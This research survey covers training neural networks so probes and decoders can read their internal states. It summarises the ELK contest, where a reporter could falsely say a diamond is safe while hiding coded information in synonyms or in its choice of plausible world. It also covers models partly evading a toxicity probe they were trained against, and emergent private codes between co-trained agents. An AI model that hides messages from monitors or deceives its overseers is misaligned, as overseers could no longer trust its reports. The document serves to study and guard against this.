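# Training models so a probe can decode their internal states, and what that pressure produces

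## What it means to train for decodability, and how to test for human meaning

Training for decodability means training a neural network so that a second network can recover information from the first one's internal states, or from a message about them. Researchers do this to inspect what an AI system has computed, including things that never appear in its output. Getting a second network to recover the information is often easy. It is harder to establish that a person can also read the result, because rewarding a network for being readable to one particular decoder can produce a code that only that decoder can read.

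### Activations, probes and decoders

A language model converts words into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers that each compute new lists, and converts the last of these back into words. The lists in between are called activations, and each belongs to one layer and one position in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of one method for reading activations, compares them to neural activity in the brain, which is also hard to interpret by looking at it. The target model is the network whose activations somebody wants to read.

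A decoder is any network that learns to recover information from an activation or a message. The simplest kind is the probe, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out how researchers normally use one. They take a model that has finished training, run it over a set of texts and record its activations at one layer. They attach a label to each activation, for instance the part of speech of the current word, and fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation. The model itself stays as it was. A linear probe makes its prediction from a weighted sum:

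score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio with an influential early use of these classifiers, which they called "probes".

A fact is decodable if a freshly fitted probe can predict it on new texts. How accurate the probe must be depends on the baseline. Belinkov reports that probes extract a good deal even from networks with random weights, and that a flexible probe can simply memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed a control task, in which the researcher randomises the labels so that only memorisation can help. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes tend to be more selective than complex ones, which is one reason to prefer them. But a linear probe's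 failure does not show that the information is missing. Belinkov describes a non-linear probe that recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, classes decodability as correlational evidence. Belinkov cites an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

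### Who learns, and from what

The main reason to reward readability is oversight. Anthropic tests whether its models behave safely by putting them through simulated situations, but a model may behave well because it has recognized the test, even if it never writes this down. Its activations might show this, but ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping any particular fact in a form that an outsider can find. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that tools for explaining a model after the fact share this weakness, and that the remedy is to make readability part of training.

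Three set-ups go under this description, and they differ in which network's weights change.

In reader-only training, the target model is frozen and only the reader (the decoder) learns. Ordinary probing works this way, and so do "activation oracles", which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes them among earlier methods. Because the target model cannot adapt to the reader, the two cannot develop a code between them. However, the reader can only recover what the target model already stores, and researchers can only train the reader on questions whose answers they already have.

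In pair training, a writer and a reader learn together on a shared score, as in the natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The writer turns an activation h into a text, the reader turns the text into an estimate ĥ of the activation, and training reduces the average squared distance between h and ĥ. The target model is frozen here as well, so training changes the text but not the internal states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective does not require the text to be readable, or even to have anything to do with what h represents. Pair training is therefore where one would expect to find a private code, which is a convention that the co-trained reader can use but other competent readers cannot.

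In target training, the weights of the target model itself change, and with them its activations. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, attaches small linear predictors, called heads, to one layer of a language model and trains everything on the sum

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × head loss

where w sets how much readability counts against ordinary performance. The heads must predict an external target, meaning a label that comes from outside the trained networks, such as a human annotation or the presence of a certain word in the text. Madsen and colleagues likewise train a language model against labels for human-readable concepts. An external target fixes what a head's output has to mean. It does not fix how the model arranges the information inside the activation, and the arrangement could still suit that one head and no other decoder.

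### Rewarding decodability and penalising detections

A developer can also use the same tools to run a detector during training, such as a probe for deception, and lower the model's score whenever the detector fires. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) restates the standard objection and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version of it: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." A model can reduce the penalty by no longer computing the unwanted content, or by computing it in a form that the detector misses. Training favours both, and the detector does not fire in either case. Byrnes accepts this argument for language models and defends only a different setup, where the detector influences the reward but the reward does not directly alter the representations that the detector reads.

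A reward for decodability penalizes a model for hiding a designated fact, because the score drops when the decoder cannot recover it. The model could still learn a private code, and the reward covers only the facts somebody chose to designate.

The evidence on penalties is more mixed than the objection suggests. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained language models against a probe for toxic content. When they used the probe to choose between preferred and rejected answers, toxicity remained detectable in the activations. When they added the probe's score as a penalty in supervised training, the models partly evaded the probe. Even with the preference method, which gave the better result, they couldn't tell whether the toxic reasoning was gone or just no longer affected the output.

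It may also matter whether the probe is refitted during training. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum post, argues that after training against a frozen probe one can probably fit another, whereas a probe refitted every hundred steps would push the model towards representations that no probe can read easily. Refitting should be less worrying when the model is rewarded for decodability, since each new probe then pushes it towards readable representations. Still, a decoder used in training is a poor test of the outcome. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* warns developers against training on every reliable method they have, which would leave them with none.

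### Measuring what a reader can use

Shannon's information theory cannot distinguish a private code from a public one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly worthless to an actual reader. Xu and colleagues therefore define a message's information relative to a class of readers, as how much the message improves the best prediction available to that class. If the class contains every possible reader, the definition reduces to Shannon's. For limited readers, decryption creates usable information, whereas no processing step can add information by Shannon's measure.

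Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, extend the idea from predictions to decisions. Let X be what the reader already has, Z the message, Y the correct answer and u a score for the reader's response, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a class of readers V, define

U(V, X) = the highest average of u that any reader in V can reach from X alone

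U(V, X and Z) = the highest average of u that any reader in V can reach from X and Z

usable information I(V) = U(V, X and Z) − U(V, X)

Steganography is the hiding of a message inside an innocent-looking one. Anwar and colleagues measure it by comparing the intended receiver with a reference reader of similar ability who lacks the code:

steganographic gap = I(receiver) − I(reference reader)

normalised gap = 1 − I(reference reader) / I(receiver)

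The normalised gap applies only when the receiver gains something from the message. It is 0 when both readers gain equally, 1 when only the receiver gains, and negative when the reference reader gains more.

A gap between decodability and human meaning can arise without any intention to hide. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be sun, rain, snow or fog, and a writer reports it with one of four pictures: a sun, a raindrop, a snowflake or a cloud. The writer and a reader are trained together and score a point whenever the reader names the right weather. There are 24 ways to assign the pictures to the kinds of weather, and the pair can reach 100% accuracy with any of them. Without a picture the reader would be right 25% of the time, so its gain is 75 percentage points. The score doesn't favour the natural assignment, so which one they settle on depends on chance events early in training.

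Now a person looks at the pictures and reads each in the natural way. Of the 24 assignments, nine agree with this reading on no pictures, eight on one, six on two, and one on all four. The average is one picture in four, or 25%, which is no better than guessing, so the normalised gap is 1 − 0/75 = 1. If all 24 assignments are equally likely, any other fixed interpretation also averages 25%.

Now suppose the training includes labels that tie the sun and the raindrop to their natural meanings. Two assignments remain. The person is always right under one and right half the time under the other, for an average of 75%. The person's gain is 50 points, so the normalised gap falls to 1 − 50/75 = 1/3.

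| Pictures fixed by labels | Assignments left | Person's average accuracy | Person's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 25% | 0 points | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 50% | 25 points | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 50 points | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 75 points | 0 |

The co-trained pair scores 100% in every row, so its own success carries no information about the last column.

The gap depends on the choice of reference reader. A person who saw three different pictures together with the true weather could work out the whole code and close the gap. A reader who is less able than the receiver can show a gap even when nobody has hidden anything, so Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several readers of different ability. They add that human readers, or models that approximate human comprehension, would give the measure a stable reference point. The gap also depends on the question, since a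 message may be clear about the weather and obscure about something else. If the experimenter fails to elicit the reference reader's best performance, the measured gap will be too large.

### Four tests

Researchers usually test decodability with a fresh probe. After training, they set aside the decoder that was trained with the model and fit a new one to labelled activations. Dingeto reports decodability only from such probes, because a co-trained head could have adapted to the model. A fresh probe guards against a representation that suits only one head, but it does not test for human meaning. It would score 100% on each of the 24 picture codes, because it learns whichever assignment is in force from labelled examples.

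An independent evaluator is a reader trained without contact with the pair under test and given no examples of the pair's code. On a random picture code, it would score 25% on average. A low score could also mean that the evaluator is weak, so Dingeto checks that it still responds to true statements while it fails on the suspected code. If the evaluator is a language model, a high score doesn't guarantee that a person could read the code. In one cipher experiment, Anwar and colleagues found that models from the same family as the one that wrote the text could partly decode it.

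Human readers give the most direct evidence. They can't read raw activations, so they need something in between, such as a text or a named component of the network. The test should measure whether people make better decisions with this material than without it. Clarity ratings are a poor substitute, because someone who sees the snowflake and answers "snow" will find the message clear even when the code uses the snowflake to mean fog. Anthropic concedes that its fluent explanations sometimes contain false details. A useful measure of legibility therefore covers both how well readers can follow the text and how well they can catch its errors.

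The remaining test is to edit the code and observe the effect. A researcher can edit an activation and see whether the target model behaves differently, which gives evidence that the model uses the information, something a probe can't show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this by rewriting an explanation, converting the change into numbers and adding these to the model's activation. A researcher can also alter one statement in a message and see whether the reader's output changes. Dingeto calls a statement grounded if flipping it makes the reconstruction worse. A private code easily passes that test, because swapping two pictures changes the co-trained reader's answer under any of the 24 assignments. Dingeto therefore checks separately whether each grounded statement is true. Wording that is grounded but false, and that an independent evaluator cannot use, indicates a private code.

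## The proposal to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI

In a contest held in early 2022, researchers worked out how a private code could arise. The contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including things that people cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI alignment. The contest entries discussed here and the objections to them are arguments about hypothetical systems, not experiments.

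### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that holds a diamond, with an AI system operating its machinery. The system relies on a predictor, a network that takes past camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the video that the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted video would look the same as if the diamond were safe. But the predictor could hardly predict the footage from a tampered camera without computing that somebody will tamper with it, so its activations should contain that fact.

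The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on scenes that people can label with confidence, for example scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and tampers only in ways that are easy to spot. They hope it will also answer honestly about scenes that people cannot judge.

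Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human concepts. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each position in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. A human simulator uses only the footage, the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. People are right about the labelled scenes, so both reporters give the same answers there. When a thief tampers undetectably, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the labels contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

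More labels of the same kind would not solve the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers training that does not favour any one system over others that are equally capable on the training data. It proves that such training may produce a system that simulates its evaluator if the evaluator would make mistakes outside training, even if it made none during training. The proof assumes that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out one of the hardest parts of the original problem. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded informally that training would have to use something besides the reporter's behaviour. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses their distinction to frame its own method.

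### From varied answers to useful answers

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts the contest's 197 proposals into families and gives counterexamples to each. Some proposals reward the reporter for varied answers, because a human simulator must give the same answers whenever the video is the same, whereas a direct translator's answers depend on what happened. This fails because the reporter can use the predictor's activations as a random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, to pick some world that fits the footage. Its answers will then vary without describing what happened.

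The next idea is to reward answers for being useful. The argument has four premises:

- The predictor's activations contain facts that the video does not show.
- A direct translator's answers pass on these facts in a simple form.
- A second network, the auxiliary model, can do some task better if it has these facts.
- Other reporters that answer the labelled questions correctly will help the auxiliary model less.

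If all four hold, then paying the reporter for the auxiliary model's success should favour direct translation. In the most common version, the auxiliary model has to guess the predictor's activations. Other entrants had it predict future observations, or attack or defend the sensors. With h for the predictor's activation and ĥ for the auxiliary model's guess, one could write the common version as

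reporter's score = score on labelled questions − w × average squared distance between h and ĥ

where w sets how much usefulness counts. The reporter and the auxiliary model are a co-trained pair, and the reward shapes a message, namely the reporter's answers, rather than the predictor's internal states. The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built in 2026 has much the same structure, with a written explanation in place of the answers.

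The fourth premise is the doubtful one, but it is more plausible when the auxiliary model has limited computing power. Suppose a reporter scrambles a 40-bit activation and uses the result to choose its answers. An auxiliary model with unlimited time could run the reporter on all 2⁴⁰ possible activations, about a trillion, and keep those that would have produced the answers it received. A limited model could not, so it would get almost no usable information from the scrambled answers, though it could immediately use a plain answer that the diamond is gone. Because the strategy rewards only usable information, the reporter would get little reward for scrambling.

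But this argument only rules out a reporter that scrambles its answers without regard to which model will use them. Training rewards the reporter for helping one particular auxiliary model, so it also favours any code that this model can decode with little computation.

### A code in the answers

The Alignment Research Center calls its first counterexample simple steganography. In it, the reporter hides information in its answers through channels that the Center considers "essentially always available", such as phrasing. If an answer has ten places where either of two synonyms would do, the choice of words can carry ten bits without changing the meaning. A human simulator could then falsely state that the diamond is safe while using its choice of synonyms to describe the predictor's activations to the auxiliary model.

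The other channel consists of questions that people cannot settle. No label constrains the answers to them, so the reporter can answer yes or no as a code requires. With n such questions there are 2ⁿ patterns of answers, and choosing one pattern conveys up to

log₂(2ⁿ) = n bits

True answers usually convey less information than an arbitrary code, because some of them are predictable. Suppose there are 100 free questions and the true answer to each is "no" 95% of the time. Each true answer then carries about 0.29 bits on average, so all 100 carry at most 29 bits, while an arbitrary code can carry 100. If the task is to reconstruct the activations, the code can therefore score better than true answers. The code can also be very simple. For example, the seventh answer could give the seventh bit of the activation.

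| Reporter | Labelled questions | Questions that people cannot settle | Help to a limited auxiliary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Correct | What the predictor's activations imply | Substantial |
| Human simulator | Correct | What a person would conclude from the video | Little beyond the video itself |
| Random-seed reporter | Correct | A random choice among possible worlds | Little |
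| Coding reporter | Correct | Whatever the code requires | Up to one bit per free answer |

The developers' own checks on the labelled questions would not distinguish any of these reporters.

Entrants proposed two main fixes. One is to strip everything from an answer except its meaning, or to ask only questions with a few possible answers, so that the reporter cannot pass information through its phrasing. The other is to require the answers to be consistent with each other, so that the reporter cannot make up each one separately. If it answers that nobody entered the vault, it cannot also answer that a thief left by the window. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow about a million patterns of answers. If only 1,024 of those patterns describe a coherent world, the answers can carry at most 10 bits instead of 20.

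### A code in the choice of world

Requiring consistent answers reduces how much information the reporter can encode in them, but it can still encode some. In the harder counterexample, the reporter describes one coherent world from among those a person would find possible given the footage. Its answers are plausible and agree with each other, but its choice of world encodes a message to the auxiliary model.

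The reporter's difficulty is finding a world that encodes its message. A crude method is to generate possible worlds at random until one works. This takes about a thousand attempts on average for a 10-bit message and about a billion for a 30-bit message. But if the world contains thirty independent details, each with two possible values, the reporter can set them one by one and send 30 bits without searching. The counterexample therefore depends on "flexible degrees of freedom", meaning details that neither the footage nor the other answers determine.

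The Alignment Research Center's simplest example is a question about what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers could exclude questions that have so little to do with the vault, but they cannot so easily exclude questions about tampering. Once a person considers tampering possible, the footage doesn't settle whether anyone tampered, who did it, how, when, or what is in the room now. The reporter may therefore use the answer that developers most need to trust as a code symbol.

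Work on steganography suggests that capacity would not be the main obstacle. In *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems*, Ryabko and Ryabko construct a scheme whose messages are statistically indistinguishable from innocent ones, while the rate of hidden information approaches the innocent source's entropy, a measure in bits of how unpredictable it is. Their result covers messages drawn independently from one fixed source, a much simpler case than descriptions of a vault. Hiding as much as possible can take a lot of computation. One approach requires finding a minimum entropy coupling, the pairing of secret messages with innocent ones that has the lowest joint entropy. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) notes that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it in polynomial time, but that existing approximations come within one bit of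 the minimum. A reporter would need only a code that scores better than honest answers, even if it isn't optimal.

The harder counterexample still depends on several assumptions. The consistency checks must leave enough details free for the reporter to encode information in them, and the reporter and the auxiliary model must be able to write and read that information with little computation. Simulating a person and using this encoding must together be easier than direct translation, which is plausible only if the predictor represents the world very differently from us. The Alignment Research Center concedes that the encoding may not be tractable in general and calls this "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption". It therefore gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeats, and honourable mentions to those that simple steganography defeats.

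In its method, one side proposes a training strategy and the other describes a situation in which it would fail. A single plausible situation is enough to reject the strategy. The counterexample therefore shows that the reward does not guarantee an honest reporter, but it does not show how often training would produce a dishonest one.

### A question-and-answer bottleneck

*ELK contest submission* (Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, 2022), one of the prize-winning proposals, builds the auxiliary model into the system itself by splitting the network into two halves. The first half, the reporter, takes in the observations and learns to answer questions about them. The second half must predict the rest of the video, and can learn about the scene only by asking the reporter questions. Supervised learning trains the whole system to predict video, while the second half learns by reinforcement which questions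 to ask. The reporter also trains on questions that people have answered. Here the pressure does reach the system's internal states, because everything the second half uses must pass through questions and answers.

Krakovna and colleagues assume that a direct translator preserves everything in the system's model of the world that human concepts can express. A human simulator passes on only what a person could have inferred. If some training videos require superhuman understanding to predict well, a system with a human simulator in the middle should predict them worse, and training should move away from it. The argument holds only if human concepts can express that understanding. If they can't, even an honest reporter would leave the second half of the system without information it needs, and training would reward the system for finding a way around the bottleneck.

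Krakovna and colleagues describe two such ways. The system might hide information in its questions and answers, or the second half might ask what the input was and make the whole prediction itself. They propose penalizing the length or entropy of the reporter's answers. They also propose a penalty modeled on generative adversarial networks, in which another network learns to tell the system's questions and answers from human ones, and the system's score falls when that network succeeds. A length penalty could make the predictions worse, though they expect the effect to be small if a high-level summary of the scene is enough to predict the video.

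Replying to a commenter who doubted that steganography had simple solutions, they said that an entropy penalty would discourage spurious variation, assuming that coded answers have higher entropy than true ones. They agreed that such simple approaches do not address the general case, and gave the harder counterexample as an instance. In the example of the 100 questions, a penalty that holds the answers to 29 bits rules out the 100-bit code but permits a code that answers "yes" 5% of the time, wherever the convention requires. That code carries as much information as the truth and can use all of it for whatever helps prediction most.

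The penalty for text that does not look human has a similar limit. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) gives the standard definition of perfect security in steganography, which is that messages carrying a secret have exactly the same distribution as messages without one. The penalty pushes the system's text towards the human distribution, but a code can survive this if it uses only choices that human text leaves open. Anwar and colleagues add that nobody knows what distribution a language model's reasoning would have without hidden messages, so methods that compare against that distribution do not apply.

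Another prize entry, *ELK Sub: Note-Taking in Internal Rollouts*, tries to disrupt the convention instead. It would paraphrase every message and have one AI decode notes written by a separately trained AI. Paraphrasing removes a code in the wording but leaves a code in the choice of world, because it preserves meaning. Swapping the notes could disrupt that code too, since separately trained systems would probably assign different meanings to the free details. The entry predicts that the systems would eventually converge on a common convention if the swapping continued through training, but that they would hide much less in the meantime.

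### A human reader in place of the auxiliary model

The Alignment Research Center argues that rewarding the reporter for being useful to people rather than to another AI, for instance by helping them predict the rest of the video, favours the human simulator. The simulator's answers describe a world that works as people expect and that fits the coming footage, so a person who reasons from them will predict the footage well. A direct translator's answers may involve mechanisms that the person does not understand. People could therefore get better at predicting the video while holding false beliefs about the diamond.

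A simulated person does not solve the problem either. In *ELK Proposal*, the predictor must hand over its work partway through to a frozen simulation of human reasoning, and later take the result back. Freezing prevents the simulated person from learning a code, but the networks on either side still train together. The Alignment Research Center describes how those networks could exploit this. The predictor could give the simulated person a description of a computer in the corner of the room whose output matters a great deal, and the person would spend the available time working out a calculation needed for the prediction. The person's beliefs would then have almost nothing to do with the vault.

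The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger found a less contrived failure. The predictor could show the simulated person what additional, imaginary cameras would record. In training, this would give the person an accurate picture and so help with prediction about as much as direct translation. It would fail when the imaginary cameras' footage would also be misleading. The proposal's author accepted this as a definite counterexample and estimated a 90% chance that no simple design avoids every counterexample.

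## Agents that invent a code to solve a shared task

The counterexamples in the contest assume that two networks with a shared score could settle on their own code. Researchers in emergent communication, the study of signals that networks develop while they learn to cooperate, have observed this repeatedly on small tasks. They train two networks together, one to write messages and the other to read them. Training also changes the networks' internal states, but the score does not depend on whether anyone can read those states.

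### The speaker and listener game

Most of the experiments use some version of a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. In the version that Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) used for *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, one round goes as follows:

1. A speaker network receives one of 1,000 arbitrary inputs.
2. The speaker sends a string of symbols, which have no meaning when training starts.
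3. A listener network, which sees only the string, names an input.
4. Both networks succeed if the listener names the input that the speaker received.

The reward depends only on this match. The listener learns in the ordinary way, from the size of its error. The speaker cannot, because a symbol either changes or stays the same, so there is no small error to pass back through the message. It learns by trial instead:

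change in the speaker's weights ∝ (b − loss) × gradient of log P(message)

The loss is the listener's error on this message, b is the recent average loss, and P is the probability that the speaker sends the message for this input. A message that led to a smaller error than usual becomes more likely, so an accidental association that works early in training tends to become permanent, as with the pictures of the weather.

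### Restrictions that made a code compositional

A code that only two agents share might still be orderly enough for an outsider to learn. A compositional code, in which parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning, is easier to learn. For example, a person who knows the words "blue" and "square" can understand "blue square" the first time they see it.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, looked for conditions that produce such codes. They used 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One network, the answerer, sees an object, while another, the asker, sees only a task, such as finding out the object's colour and shape. The asker sends a symbol, the answerer replies with one, and they do this twice. The asker then names the two values. Both networks get a reward of +1 if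 the pair of values is right and −10 otherwise.

In all three settings that Kottur and colleagues tried, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the objects used in training, but their accuracy on new combinations of colour, shape and style differed greatly between settings.

| Symbols (asker / answerer) | Answerer's memory | Code that emerged | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 / 64 | Yes | Arbitrary pairs of symbols for each whole object | 25.6% |
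| 3 / 12 | Yes | Pairs of symbols for pairs of values, with no fixed meaning for a single symbol | 38.5% |
| 3 / 4 | No | One symbol for each value of the attribute asked about | 74.4% |

Spare capacity explains much of this. With 64 symbols, two replies can take 4,096 forms, far more than the 64 objects require, so the answerer can ignore the questions and send a code that identifies the object. With 12 symbols, the replies can still take 144 forms, but with four they can take only 16, exactly the number of possible pairs of values. Without memory, the answerer also cannot tell the first round from the second, so a symbol has to mean the same thing in both. However, Kottur and colleagues introduced the smallest vocabulary and the loss of memory together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The test set also had only about 13 objects.

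The researchers interpreted the codes themselves, by comparing symbols with objects they already knew, and did not test whether other people could understand them. Even the compositional code is arbitrary. There are 6 ways to assign the three question symbols and 24 ways to assign the four answer symbols for each question, so 6 × 24³ = 82,944 versions of the code score the same. The compositional code is still quicker for a person to learn, because fifteen associations, three for the questions and twelve for the answers, are enough to read any of the 64 objects.

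Realistic inputs do not seem to supply the missing pressure. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) trained speakers and listeners on photographs of people, animals and round objects. The listeners picked the right photograph about 95% of the time, but similar photographs were hardly more likely than dissimilar ones to get similar messages. An algorithm that searches the messages for fixed patterns found that one speaker used a whole string of symbols for "skateboarding", no part of which had a meaning on its own. The algorithm needs researchers to label the pictures first, and the study again had no outside readers.

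### Long messages for common inputs

An unrestricted code can take whatever form is easiest for the listener network. Human languages give short forms to common words, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether networks also give short messages to common inputs. They gave the inputs frequencies like those of words, with the most common appearing 13% of the time and the rarest a thousandth as often, and allowed messages of up to 30 symbols.

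The successful pairs identified more than 99% of the inputs, but they used the longest messages for the most common ones. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, messages averaged 29.4 symbols, weighted by how often each input appeared. The same average is 3.7 letters for the thousand most common English words, and the shortest possible code would need 2.3 symbols.

To find the cause, Chaabouni and colleagues examined networks before any training. Untrained speakers produced symbols at random, with no preference for length. The researchers fed several codes to untrained listeners and measured the distances between the resulting internal states, since more distant states are easier to tell apart. The long invented messages produced the greatest distances, while human words were comparatively hard to distinguish. Long messages therefore helped the listener and took the speaker no extra effort. People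 behave similarly in experiments where longer messages are no harder to produce.

Chaabouni and colleagues then made length costly by training on

total loss = listener's loss + α × message length

With α = 0.5, the average message length fell to 7.2 symbols, and common inputs now had the shorter messages. But fewer training runs succeeded, and the number fell further as α rose. The penalty removed one difference from human language, but the shorter messages could be just as arbitrary as the long ones, and the researchers did not ask people to read either kind.

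### Partners from another training run

A simple test of whether a code is private is to give its messages to a listener from a different training run. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, did this with a simulated aerial observer and a ground vehicle. The observer sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and at each step it sends the vehicle one of four symbols. The vehicle must drive to the goal but can sense it only within 0.7 metres. They trained 25 pairs that differed only in the random starting point of training, then tested each observer with the vehicle from every other run, for 600 combinations.

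Partners from the same run reached the goal in 98.0% of episodes, compared with 14.4% for partners from different runs. A hand-written controller that picks a sector without any message succeeds in 24.2%, so an unfamiliar partner's messages were worse than none. The symbols did carry information, since a lookup table from symbols to sectors, fitted within one run, was right 54% of the time, compared with 45% for always choosing the most common sector. The same table was right 27% of the time on symbols from other runs.

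Chauhan and Bera had a theoretical reason to expect that this could be repaired. The 24 picture codes for the weather are all relabellings of each other. They sort the weather into the same four groups and differ only in which picture goes with which group, so finding the right permutation of the pictures is enough to translate between any two. Their theorem gives conditions under which the same holds for all optimal codes in a task with many steps. The proof has three main steps:

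- A code's value depends on which situations it groups together, and not on the symbols it gives to the groups.
- There are finitely many groupings, and if no two have the same value, exactly one is best.
- Every optimal code uses this grouping, so any two optimal codes differ only in their labels.

The labels may also change with context, which here means information both partners have. A symbol could stand for the north sector early in an episode and the east sector later, as long as both partners make the switch. The theorem also requires varied tasks and a channel too narrow to convey everything useful. The condition about ties can fail even in a small problem. When Chauhan and Bera enumerated every code for one such problem, they found that with two symbols the best codes formed a single family, but with three they formed two unrelated families.

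They then looked for relabellings that would translate between the codes from the 25 runs. The best single permutation for each pair of runs closed 17% of the gap between 0.144 and 0.980, which would raise success to about 0.29. Using a separate permutation for each of four contexts closed 15%. Aligning shuffled data, which should have contained nothing to align, closed 9%, so part of this small gain was an artefact.

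Alignment by context failed partly for lack of data. Episodes end when the vehicle reaches the goal, so few lasted into the later contexts. The four contexts contained on average about 1,270, 485, 9 and 2 steps, and no method can reliably estimate a permutation of four symbols from two steps. Chauhan and Bera conclude that their tasks cannot test the theorem. Alignment might fail even with more data, because the theorem covers only optimal codes and training need not find one. The learned symbols reflected both the goal's sector and the direction the vehicle had to steer. If two runs combine these differently, they group situations differently, so renaming the symbols cannot translate one code into the other.

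No people tried to read these codes. Vehicles from other runs served as an independent test, and their failure to read the codes is good evidence that each code was private to its pair. The pairs did find a working code for this task. In another task, where two robot arms move a bar, the arms did no better with learned messages than with none unless training started from a receiver that could already use a hand-made code.

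### What a probe finds in the symbols

*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (Zhang, 2026) compares an invented code with a hand-made one. Two agents start in corners of a 5 × 5 grid and must stand on a treasure at the same time. Each sees its own position and the treasure but not its partner, and can send one of four symbols at every step. In one condition the agents learned what to send, and in the other a fixed rule chose the symbol based on the treasure's direction from the sender. Zhang ran each condition ten times and fitted a probe to predict the sender's situation from its symbols.

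The probe was right 58% of the time for the invented code, against 25% by chance and 100% for the hand-made code. Agents with the invented code finished in 28.7 steps on average, compared with 43.2 for agents with the hand-made code. Zhang takes this as evidence that forcing agents to use a code humans can understand makes them less efficient.

The probe result shows that the invented code carried some of the information in the hand-made rule, and it may have carried other information that the probe did not measure. The difference in speed between the two groups may have more to do with how easily the networks learned to move than with the quality of the codes. An agent that sees the treasure can walk to it in at most eight moves and wait there, without any messages, and both groups were far slower than that. Zhang also assumed that people would understand the hand-made code, but did not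 test this.

A probe also doesn't show whether the partner uses the information the probe finds. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents on simple two-player games with a message channel. In some cases, a message predicted its sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. They therefore recommend changing the message and measuring how the receiver's behaviour changes, which is the editing test applied to symbols.

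### Training for unfamiliar partners

The failure between training runs can be avoided. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, divided each episode into a lesson and a test. In the lesson, a teacher and a student both see three items in turn, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. In the test, only the teacher sees an item, and the student has to name it from the symbol the teacher sends.

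After ordinary training, the networks scored perfectly with partners from their own run but only 0.39 with unfamiliar partners, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing. They had stored one fixed code in their weights, so they did not need the lesson. Cope and Schoots prevented this by interfering with the channel. In channel permutation, every episode applies a random permutation to the symbols, so the student must learn the current code from the lesson. Success with unfamiliar partners rose to 0.96. In message mutation, single symbols change at random during the lesson, and the teacher must detect and adopt the change. Success reached 0.98 with a 30% chance of mutation, but fell to 0.49 when every symbol was mutated, because the teachers no longer learned to give different items different symbols.

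Channel randomisation trains the networks to explain a code before using it, but does not make the symbols themselves more meaningful. The unfamiliar partners also received three labelled examples that Chauhan and Bera's vehicles did not have. A person could probably follow such a short lesson, but Cope and Schoots tested only networks trained by the same method. The method also requires a stage at which both sides can see what a symbol refers to. Overseers would not have such a stage for facts they cannot check.

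### Tests with people

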